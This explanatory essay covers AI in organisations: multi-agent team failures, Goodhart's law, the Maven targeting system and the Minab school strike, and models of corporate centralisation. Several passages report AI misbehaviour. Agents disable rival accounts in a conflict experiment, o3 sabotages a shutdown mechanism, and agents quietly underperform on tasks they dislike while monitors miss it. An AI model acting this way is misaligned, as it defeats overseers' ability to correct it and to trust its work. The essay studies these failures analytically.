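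The evidence from tasks without a reliable checker is thinner and less encouraging. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes how 50 agents using GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in the video game Minecraft with one instruction, to "build a thriving civilization". They cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. The agent listed first in the directory became the leader, and the others asked her for approvals. The group sent about 5,900 messages, or one per agent every minute and a half, and drew up a ration ledger, written rules and permits, while the agents sat in crowded shelters, short of food. A single run in a game is weak evidence about offices, but these agents found it easier to create an administration than to achieve the goal it was meant to serve.

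### What has changed since 2025

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), the standard account of how agent teams fail, sorts failures into three broad groups: poorly specified tasks and roles, breakdowns between agents, and weak checking of results. Incomplete checks made up 8.2% of the failures and incorrect checks 9.1%. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) argues that breakdowns between agents are the hardest to fix. Better instructions can clarify a role, but they don't help much when agents misjudge what other agents need to know, and fixing that requires a different structure.

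The first Fermat run supports his view. The early attempts failed in much the way Cemri and colleagues had described, and a shared map of the work fixed the problem. By the second run, a plain database did the same job.

Better models probably explain part of the change. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that the elaborate prompts many agent teams then relied on were unlikely to last. Martin's team fits that prediction, with its two roles and few instructions. But its stronger model and ready-made milestones could explain the result without any special training in teamwork.

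Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result. They still have trouble working with long-lived peers that have their own goals when there is no clear hierarchy. The proof teams largely avoided this difficulty because every agent was trying to prove the same theorem, whereas departments in a real organisation often have different goals.

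### When the measure replaces the aim

Even a single department can drift from its goal by pursuing the number used to measure it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking an aim once it becomes a target. If the hospital group rewards storekeepers for always having five days' supply, one storekeeper can hoard supplies while another hospital runs out. If it counts operations cancelled for lack of supplies, staff can lower the count by recording a different reason.

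AI adds a less obvious version of the problem because it can compare so many plans. Suppose the true savings from the available plans have a standard deviation of $10,000, the software's estimates contain random errors of the same size, and both are normally distributed. If the buyer picks the plan with the highest estimate out of ten, its estimated savings will be about $21,800 above the average plan's, but its actual savings will be only about $10,900 above. With 1,000 plans, those figures rise to about $45,800 and $22,900. The wider search finds a better plan, but it also doubles the gap between estimated and actual savings, because picking the highest estimate favours plans whose savings were overestimated.

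More searching still helps in this example because the errors are random. It can do harm when some plans score well by exploiting a gap in the measure, such as a plan that saves money by leaving one small hospital with nothing, because a more thorough search is more likely to find such a plan. The usual remedies are to use several measures that are hard to game at the same time, to keep some of them out of the target that the search optimises, and to have someone review the winning plan before the organisation adopts it.

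### When departments send their own agents

Suppose each of the nine hospitals tells its own agent to secure supplies. Every agent could do exactly what its hospital asked, and the hospitals could still end up bidding against each other for the same boxes.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested arrangements of this kind using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, with simulated users and everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four test settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Depending on the model and the setting, the agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

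The remedies also depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For group orders, software that blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failures than running the task again. Offices already use similar rules, but having one agent act for everybody is more awkward in practice, because somebody has to decide whose wishes it should favour when there isn't enough for all.

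Conflicts can become more serious when agents don't know about each other. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic experiment that put three agents with incompatible instructions into one software project. None knew about the others. When changes interfered with their work, the agents assumed the obstruction was deliberate and escalated, in some cases by disabling rival accounts. The researchers had set up the conflict on purpose. A shared record of who was doing what might have prevented the misunderstanding, but someone with authority over all three agents would still have needed to decide which instruction took priority.

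### When an agent doesn't pursue the goal it was given

An agent may also depart from a clear and consistent instruction. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing an employment contract. A contract can't cover every circumstance, and neither can the rewards that developers use to train an AI system. Training makes the system good at pursuing some goal, but its developers can't be sure which one.

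Hadfield and Koh give examples from models that are now old. Researchers trained one model to write insecure code, and it also began recommending an assassin to a user with marital troubles. In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down.

Some departures from the shared goal could be harder to notice. Suppose training has left an agent averse to some tasks, such as taking stock away from a small hospital. The agent could refuse openly, which would let a person decide whether to change the task or give it to someone else. But it could also do poor work without saying that it objects, and its manager would then believe the task is hard.

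OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. A proof checker such as Lean would not have solved the problem either, because it can reject a false proof but can't detect whether an agent that submits nothing has tried its best. Another worker in a mixed team might complete the task, but in a team of 1,000 copies of one model, the others may well hold back too. A manager could look for the problem by giving agents the same work with a different stated purpose, but would first have to suspect that the purpose matters.

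## Military command: the Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike

In a war, a data error like the hospital group's wrong stock record can send a missile into the wrong building. The US military does much of its targeting through the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and passes tasks between the people who find targets, choose them and fire at them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The official US target database still listed the site as a military facility.

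### From drone video to a command system

When Project Maven began in 2017, drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project first applied computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to that video. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the project then expanded. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, wanted AI to connect intelligence more closely with operations. At the time, staff collected and processed data, asked for permission and matched weapons to targets largely by hand.

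Cukor found a willing partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps worked with at least 21 software and AI companies in 90-day cycles. Developers changed the software, soldiers used it in an exercise, and developers worked on whatever had gone wrong in the next cycle. For example, soldiers noticed that a recognition algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Other services connected their own tools in October 2021, and the Space Force's operations were added in February 2023. NATO members joined an exercise that same year, and NATO later bought its own version of the software.

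By 2026 Maven had become a general command system. More than 179 data feeds ran into it, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026). It had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The military had also added language models, including Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was in dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, directed military leaders to make Maven a formal "program of record", which gives a system a settled place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) adds that the department had raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion the year before.

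### One target, from sighting to strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a road. The steps in this example are those that soldiers practise in Scarlet Dragon.

1. **Identification.** Computer vision highlights a shape in the image that resembles a launcher. An analyst looks at it and decides whether it is one, or only a fuel lorry.
2. **Location.** The software puts the sighting on a map that also shows friendly forces. If a drone saw a similar vehicle an hour earlier, somebody has to decide whether the two sightings are of the same launcher, which is record linkage again.
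3. **Legal filtering.** Staff remove anything that is not a lawful military target. The software can bring up what the databases contain about the place and its neighbours, but the duty to tell military objects from civilian ones belongs to the commander.
4. **Prioritisation.** The software can propose an order. The commander decides whether this launcher matters more than a radar station or a fuel depot.
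5. **Assignment.** The software helps match the target to a unit and a weapon, and sends the request up the chain of command. An officer with the authority to do so approves or refuses it.
6. **Firing.** The unit fires. Analysts then study new images and store their assessment of the damage in the same system.

Formally, people keep the authority to decide. Probasco describes Maven as a decision-support system that lets operators decide faster within existing army doctrine. But the software affects which options they consider. A commander who receives a list of 1,000 possible targets chooses among those 1,000, and may never learn what else the system could have shown. Maven also tailors what each user sees to their role and security clearance, so an approving officer may see a request without the images and notes behind it.

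US doctrine includes a further check, called target vetting, in which staff examine whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. This step is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. A building that entered a database decades ago needs much more vetting than a launcher photographed this morning, because the information about the building may be out of date.

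### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of the US military's cell for urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. More than 2,000 staff supported that cell, which many regard as the most efficient in the military's history.

If each cell handled 100 targets a day and everyone worked 12 hours, the larger cell would spend 240 staff hours on each target and the smaller one 2.4. Most of the hours saved were probably spent on clerical work that nobody would want back, such as copying coordinates between systems or waiting for access to an image. But people doing this work sometimes notice errors in a file, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of that accidental checking was lost.

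The comparison has other limits. The corps achieved its result in exercises, which end with live fire at practice targets, and Probasco relied partly on interviews with unnamed participants and contractors. Her subject was how the military built the system, so she doesn't define "performance" or give error rates for either cell. The two numbers also may not count the same kinds of work. The 20 people sat in the cell itself, while the 2,000 included everyone the larger cell could draw on, and the smaller figure leaves out the companies that built and maintained Maven. The comparison is good evidence that software can replace a great deal of staff work, but it provides no evidence that 20 people make as few mistakes as 2,000.

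General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by targeting efficiency rather than by whether the developers had delivered particular features. Probasco credits this with giving the team freedom to change direction, and it seems a sensible way to manage software. But Goodhart's law applies here too, because the team was working towards speed and output, which are easier to test on a firing range than accuracy about who is inside a building.

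Army leaders have a more ambitious goal of firing units making 1,000 "high-quality" decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike it. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, so either many people would have to decide at the same time or each would have to rely heavily on what the software had prepared. Probasco doesn't report that any unit has reached this goal.

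### Thirteen thousand targets

The military used Maven on a much larger scale in the war with Iran, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, a result he called "magic on the battlefield".

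The user figure shows real demand, although Feinberg's order gave commands a reason to sign up whether or not they liked the software. The figure does not show what the new users do with the software or whether they make better decisions than before.

Stanley's figure works out at about 342 targets a day. It measures activity, like the number of orders the hospital buyer places in a week. An airfield could count as one target or as 50, depending on whether planners list the whole base or each hangar. A strike on a decoy or the wrong building would add as much to the total as a strike on a working launcher. Even a strike on the right target may matter little if the enemy repairs the runway in two days or had already moved the aircraft.

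Military success depends on what the enemy can no longer do, and political success on what its government then agrees to or gives up. Neither can be inferred from the number of targets destroyed. For years in Vietnam, US commanders reported enemy dead as a sign of progress, and units learned to report large numbers, while North Vietnam replaced its losses and kept fighting. Judging the Iran campaign would require knowing how much the strikes reduced Iran's ability to fire missiles and for how long, how many munitions were used, how many people were killed, and whether the United States achieved its war aims.

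Stanley raised one of these problems himself when, after giving the figure, he asked whether the military's supply chains could support such a campaign over months or years. A force that can strike 342 targets a day will run down its missiles sooner than a slower one. He also said that the department had underestimated the length of wars before. In his view, the military is now very good at using data tactically but much weaker at connecting that use with logistics and procurement.

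### How long a reviewer has

Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Both figures are capacities, and both are far above the average number of targets struck per day in Iran. Strikes were more frequent than that average in the opening days of the war. According to press reports that The Decoder cites, Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days.

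A hypothetical team of 20 reviewers illustrates the effect on human review. If each works a 12-hour shift, the team has 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, a day.

| Targets to review in a day | Targets per reviewer | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average number struck in Iran) | 17 | 42 |
| 1,000 (capacity before language models) | 50 | 14.4 |
| 5,000 (capacity with language models) | 250 | 2.9 |
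| 12,000 (1,000 an hour for 12 hours) | 600 | 1.2 |

The table overstates the time available for each target because it makes no allowance for meals, meetings or difficult cases. At 5,000 targets a day, a reviewer who spends half an hour on one doubtful building has no time to review ten others. An army could hire more reviewers, but it would need 100 to restore 14.4 minutes per target at that rate, which would undo part of the staff saving that made the software attractive.

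Short review times make automation bias worse. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one soldier's experience, retold by a reporter, so it doesn't show how common the habit is. The problem is older than Maven. In 2003, largely automatic Patriot air-defence batteries, whose crews had learned to trust them, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

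Even diligent reviewers can learn from experience to stop checking. Suppose that one proposal in 200 is wrong. A reviewer who accepts all 250 proposals in a shift is right 99.5% of the time and lets through about one bad target a day. A colleague who checks each one properly falls behind, and almost always finds that the machine was right. Neither is likely to hear about the mistakes, because news of a wrong target may take weeks to come back, if it ever does.

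Extra review time helps only if the reviewer can use it to examine new information. Three people who read the same wrong database entry are no better than three copies of one checking program. They may also do harm, because three approvals make the file look more reliable.

### The school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its building had once been part of the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that found a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above years before the strike.

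In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Like the storekeeper's email about the infusion lines, the analyst's note was correct, but the people making the decisions did not look where it was recorded. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

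The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. Its age had already caused trouble in the mid-2010s, when some of the target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule.

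Maven recommended the site as a target on the morning of 28 February 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reviewed its targets before the war began. It is still unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting for this target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign.

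Two Tomahawk cruise missiles then hit the school and its grounds. Counts of the dead differ. A UN mission reported 157. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gives at least 175, the highest civilian toll of any strike in the war up to then. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

### Old data, or too much trust in the software

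President Trump at first blamed Iran. Turse reports that by 11 March the Pentagon's early findings pointed to a US "targeting error", without specifying what kind.

One explanation mainly blames an error in a database. It is the main theme of the *Los Angeles Times* account and of an essay excerpted in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database listed the building as a military facility, and any process that started from that entry was likely to go wrong, whether people or software carried it out. A 1999 case that involved no AI system offers some support. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The embassy had moved three years earlier, but US databases still listed it at its old address.

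In September 2026 Bloomberg published a fuller account, based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry (summarised in Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). The officials confirmed that the intelligence was outdated and the site wrongly classified, and said that at least some analysts had seen the changes. They also blamed compressed timelines for reviewing targets and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, adds from the same reporting that staffing cuts had contributed, including deep cuts to an office for protecting civilians, and that the military had relied on the AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

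The two explanations are compatible. The bad record explains how a school came to be on a list of possible targets, and haste, thin staffing and trust in the software would explain why nobody removed it. Correcting the database in 2019 would almost certainly have prevented the strike. One person spending half an hour checking the target against a recent photograph would probably have prevented it too.

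AI's contribution is harder to assess. The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall had been standing for at least three years by then, so the imagery should have given a careful reviewer some reason for doubt. That supports the officials who blamed the rushed review. But staff had also failed to correct the entry when they examined the building in earlier years, presumably under less pressure.

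Staffing problems also predate the recent cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades when the military focused on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Shanahan saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He helped bring AI into the US military, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failures or those of the commands that use it.

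Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer an explanation that spares their office. A database agency has reason to blame a hurried review, while commanders have reason to blame the database or the machine. The records that could settle the matter would show what the reviewer of this target saw on the screen, how many minutes the review took and whether anyone asked for a newer image.

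David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but the software could still have contributed to the strike. Automation bias is a fault in how people make final decisions, so an officer who approved the strike after a glance at Maven's recommendation would be consistent with both Petraeus's account and Bloomberg's.

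### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report described in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

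In the latest reports, from mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the report on the strike would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg. The Chinese-language newspaper report *美國五角大樓擬將伊朗學校致命空襲調查報告推遲至中期選舉後* (星島日報, 2026) adds that lawmakers called the delay shameful. Asked about its databases, the Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address the flaws and described its analysts' work as thorough.

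Others have not waited for the Pentagon's findings. The UN mission that counted 157 dead found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In November the Iranian government submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster PressTV.

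The delay does practical as well as political harm. More than 100,000 people now use Maven. If the inquiry found that reviewers trusted it too much, those users need to know which kinds of recommendation went wrong, and they may repeat the mistake while the findings remain secret.

### Whether speed can save civilians

The military's first answer to such worries is that commanders always make the final decision. Its second, more interesting answer is that faster work with better data can spare civilians who would have died under a slower process.

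The argument is strongest for targets that move. If six hours pass between photographing a launcher and striking it, the launcher may have left and a family may have parked in its place, which is much less likely if the delay is ten minutes. Speed can also free time for judgement, since an analyst who no longer copies coordinates by hand can use that time to check the building next door. Probasco's account supports part of this. She describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error at every stage, from collecting the data to granting permission.

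Speed helps little with a building that has stood in the same place for decades. Waiting a day for a new image of the school at Minab would have done little harm. A sensible rule might therefore allow quick decisions for launchers but require slower ones for fixed sites with old records. The time saved also has to go into checking. Commanders under pressure can just as easily use it to strike more targets, and the aim of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that many would like to.

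The case for better data is more convincing, and Minab is the best evidence for it. The fact that would have saved the school had been in an American system for almost seven years. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that they hope AI will catch such errors, for example by comparing each target with a public service like Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person to check.

A rough calculation shows why this could work. Suppose the same 20 reviewers receive 5,000 proposals a day, and 50 of these are actually civilian sites. An automatic comparison that catches 90% of the civilian sites and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 45 civilian sites and about 248 military ones. The reviewers could spend half an hour on each of these 293 cases and still have more than a minute for each of the others. Without the comparison, they would have 2.9 minutes for each site and wouldn't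 know which ones needed more.

All the rates in this example are invented, and even at those rates, five civilian sites would still get through with very little review. The comparison also has to use information that doesn't come from the target database, or it would only confirm the old entry. Public maps are incomplete in many places where armies fight. An enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school, and after enough false alarms reviewers might start to approve real schools as targets.

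There is no evidence that any of this has reduced civilian deaths. The published figures for Maven cover staff, users, capacity and targets struck, but not wrong targets or civilians killed per strike. A fair test would compare similar strikes with and without the software, or with and without an automatic check, and would need a reliable count of deaths on the ground. As an easier first step, the military could run such a check on the targets it struck in Iran to see whether it would have flagged the school, and how many other sites it would have flagged.

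After the *Los Angeles Times* published its account, the Pentagon announced a new programme for AI agents. The replacement for the 1980s database was still years late.

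## Companies: when AI favours central control and when it does not

Businesses began moving decisions from local managers to headquarters well before language models existed. In the 1980s the American bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops through a central computer system. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as an early example of what AI could do more widely. The software used forecasts of customer traffic to decide when each shop should mix dough, which cookies it should promote, whether it needed extra staff and when it should hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

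By 1986 the Mrs. Fields company owned all 350 of its shops and had few layers of management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. Headquarters still depended on people near the shops to explain figures that the computer could only report. The Los Angeles Times (1987) described a phone call in which Fields told a manager that his new store was down 56% and that he had to find out why.

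From 1987, Walmart used a private satellite network to send each store's sales of each item to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas. A system launched in 1991 wrote replenishment orders for each store, and central buyers decided what each store would stock and how much. Suppliers saw the same live data, so Walmart could coordinate closely with manufacturers without buying them. A company can therefore centralise decisions about its own branches and still leave much of the work to other companies.

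Both systems worked mainly from facts that a till can record. Advanced AI can use much more, so headquarters could take over many more decisions. Whether it should depends partly on how this affects local managers' motivation.

### Who should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model starts from ownership, because the owner of a business decides whatever its contracts leave open. Suppose a chain has ten cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. A manager who owns her café has good reason to make the effort, since she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns the café, she would keep none of it after a falling-out.

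But headquarters can make the cafés work together, for example by moving staff from a quiet branch to a busy one, and this can raise the return on everybody's effort. Central ownership is better if that gain outweighs the managers' loss of motivation. The model describes the trade-off with four quantities:

- N is the number of local units, here ten cafés.
- K is the number of units that headquarters has the capacity to coordinate.
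- λ (lambda) is the coordination gain. If λ is 1.5, joint direction raises the return on a manager's effort by half.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy, the share of that return (before any coordination gain) that a manager could get without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

The parties split the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. A manager joins before headquarters in half of these orders, so what she could achieve alone has a weight of 0.5. With ten cafés, partnerships between a manager and headquarters have a weight of about 0.41. The remaining weight of 0.09 is for the whole group working together and is the same whoever owns the cafés.

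Now count the return on a manager's effort in an uncoordinated partnership with headquarters as 1, and suppose α is 0.5. If the managers own the cafés, each has an incentive of 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66, which makes 6.6 for all ten. If headquarters owns them, the managers lose their fallback, and only the K cafés that headquarters can handle bring an incentive, of 0.41λ each. With K = 5 the total is 2.05λ, which exceeds 6.6 once λ passes 3.22. For any number of similar units, central ownership is better if:

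λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

| Cafés headquarters can coordinate (of ten) | Threshold for λ if α = 0 | If α = 0.5 | If α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 8.06 | 11.11 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 3.22 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.22 |

Within the model, central ownership is better if λ exceeds the threshold, but it can also be better when λ is below it, because headquarters also makes an effort and has more reason to do so when it owns everything. Suppose K is 10, α is 0.5 and λ is 1.5, just under the threshold of 1.61. Leaving out the part of incentives that ownership doesn't affect, the managers' incentives are about 7% weaker under central ownership, while those of headquarters are at least 50% stronger. Which arrangement produces more depends on whose effort matters more to the business.

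### What AI changes in the model

AI affects the result in two ways. First, it codifies local knowledge, which means recording it in a form that others can use. If only the manager knows the neighbourhood, headquarters can own her café but can't run it well without her. In their formal version of Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that managers should then own the cafés, however large the potential gain from coordination. Once software has learned from her sales, messages and conversations, the knowledge can move to headquarters, and the threshold above begins to apply.

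The second change is an increase in K. A head office that can follow only two of its ten cafés closely can make little use of knowledge about the other eight. AI that reads and compares reports from all ten raises K from 2 to 10, and with α at 0.5 the threshold falls from 8.06 to 1.61.

Even the lower figure requires joint direction to raise the return on each manager's effort by 61%. With K at 10, a chain that gains just 10% would meet the condition only if its managers could get less than about 8% of the return on their own. Greater processing capacity therefore doesn't make central control worthwhile when the branches have little to coordinate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't measure λ or α for any real company, so the numbers illustrate how the forces interact but can't be used to predict how far a particular business will centralise.

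The formula also compares only two extremes, where headquarters owns every unit or none. A chain that can coordinate five cafés could buy those five and leave the rest independent. It could also buy coffee beans centrally, where scale matters, while managers kept control of the menu.

Mrs. Fields later shared ownership of its shops with franchisees. By 1993, when the company was in financial trouble, franchisees ran 380 of its 780 shops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Forever Chipper*. About a decade later, the Deseret News reported that its successor sold through 2,933 franchisees, although that figure included several other food chains the successor had bought. A franchisee has much of the motivation that an owner has in the model, but still follows the brand's rules. The change suggests that a chain can want both central planning and managers with a stake in the result. It doesn't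 prove that the central computer system had failed, because franchising also lets a company in difficulty open shops with other people's money.

### Where local control survives

Some knowledge is hard to record because people pick it up through their senses. A café manager may notice that a regular customer is upset, or that the milk smells slightly wrong. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the person on the spot to keep making decisions that depend on such signals. They expect the same for rare cases, at least until AI gets better at handling them.

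Recorded local knowledge has to be updated because neighbourhoods change. If headquarters takes over the menu, the manager has less reason to notice that a new office has opened across the road and its staff want breakfast, so the recorded knowledge slowly goes out of date. Headquarters could pay managers for useful observations, but judging which ones are useful may itself require local knowledge. The problem is worse in unsettled times, when Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect quick local reactions to be especially valuable.

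Communication delay can also favour local control, but in fewer businesses. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because a radio signal takes minutes to arrive, and trading firms put their computers next to the exchange to save fractions of a second. A café can wait a few seconds for an answer from head office. Even where speed matters, the local decision-maker may be another AI system, in which case decisions are spread among machines and human managers gain no authority.

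The law can keep decisions local even when centralising them would be cheaper. Privacy rules may stop a company from pooling customer data, competition authorities can block a merger, and licensing rules can require a physician or an engineer to make certain decisions personally. Customers may also insist on a human decision. But these limits work only if someone enforces them. As with target reviews in Maven, a physician's approval provides little protection if she has no time to check the decision.

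### Better information for front-line workers

AI can also help headquarters pass knowledge to local managers. If headquarters can give a café manager its price forecasts and supplier records in a form she can use, she may be able to make decisions that used to need a specialist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can make decentralisation possible where it wasn't before, although they expect the need for coordination to favour central control when units depend heavily on one another.

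Palantir sells its software partly on the promise that it will help workers make decisions locally. In Stratechery's 2023 interview, Ted Mabrey described giving a factory worker everything needed for "my local decision", with AI helping to decide which job to do first. The worker would see a different view on screen from the chief executive. But Shyam Sankar also promised executives "a steering wheel" that links their strategy to decisions throughout the company. The same software could therefore give factory workers more independence or let executives direct them more closely.

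Whether the software gives workers more control depends on what they may do after seeing its recommendation. Suppose it recommends fixing machine A before machine B, but the worker knows machine B has started making an odd noise. If she can change the order and explain later, the software has strengthened her judgement. If she needs a supervisor's permission, or if each departure from the plan counts against her, she has better information but no more authority. Neither Mabrey nor Sankar gave figures on how often workers overrule the software, or what happens to them when they do.

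Human judgement doesn't always improve the result. Hadfield and Koh describe a rule for arranging a series of checks when there is a known right answer. Each checker's score is its chance of correcting an error divided by its chance of introducing one, and the checker with the highest score should go last. Suppose a clerk corrects 60% of wrong orders and spoils 2% of right ones, while software corrects 90% and spoils 1%. Their scores are 30 and 90. If 10% of orders start out wrong, about 1.5% end up wrong when the software goes last, compared with 2.7% when the clerk does.

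A company that gives the clerk the final word in this case accepts nearly twice as many errors. It may still have a good reason, such as wanting to keep someone accountable or doubting that the software's error rate will hold in unusual conditions. The rule also doesn't apply to questions without a known right answer, such as whether a café should give up some profit to keep a loyal customer.

### Why AI could make companies smaller

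AI could also change how much work a company does itself. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained the size of companies by comparing the cost of directing work internally with the cost of buying it on the market, where a buyer has to find suppliers, negotiate and enforce contracts.

Suppose a hospital group can wash a load of laundry for $100, plus $20 for managing its own staff. An outside laundry charges $90, but finding it, negotiating and checking its work add $35. Keeping the laundry in-house is cheaper, at $120 compared with $125. If AI halves both coordination costs, the figures become $110 and $107.50, and the group should buy the service. If AI halves only the internal cost, the in-house laundry's advantage grows from $5 to $15. The effect on the company's size depends on which coordination cost falls further and how large each was at the start.

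In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that market costs will fall further in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine, law and software. A specialist supplier can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules over hundreds of clients, while a company that does everything itself has to update each department. They describe a business shaped like an hourglass. At the top, customers state what they want through an interface that adapts to them. In the middle, a thin layer of shared technical standards passes the work to competing specialist AI agents at the bottom.

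This arrangement saves money only if checking the work stays cheap. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers has two parts. The first is proportional to k<sup>γ</sup>, with γ (gamma) below 1, and covers checking each supplier separately. This cost per supplier falls as k grows because the company can reuse its tests. The second is proportional to qk², where q can stand for the chance that the task requires comparing the suppliers' work with one another.

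Suppose γ is 0.5 and both unit costs are 1. If no tasks need such comparisons, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the checking cost from 2 to 4. If 5% of tasks need them, the same increase in suppliers raises the average cost from 2.8 to 16.8. Buying from many specialists therefore suits work that comes in separable pieces, like market research, but is poorly suited to a bank's central ledger, where every entry has to agree with the others.

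Klein and Wieczorek expect companies to grow larger where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, so they disagree with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mainly about fast-changing fields. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig stress that headquarters will be able to learn and process much more, but Klein and Wieczorek think the cost of keeping so many internal systems up to date will grow faster than that ability.

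They also name four ways in which control could move back to the centre:

- The owner of the middle layer could become a gatekeeper that sets prices and decides which suppliers get work.
- Constantly changing interfaces could confuse users, so that coordination becomes difficult again.
- Legal liability could remain expensive however cheap computing becomes. A 1-in-10,000 chance of ruining a $1 million order costs $100 on average, even if the agent runs for pennies.
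- Companies that sell accountability for agents' mistakes could gather much of the business around themselves.

The first and last could reinforce each other, because a gatekeeper has good reason to sell the insurance too. This would produce many tiny suppliers and a few very large intermediaries. Counting companies would then be a misleading way to judge who was in control.

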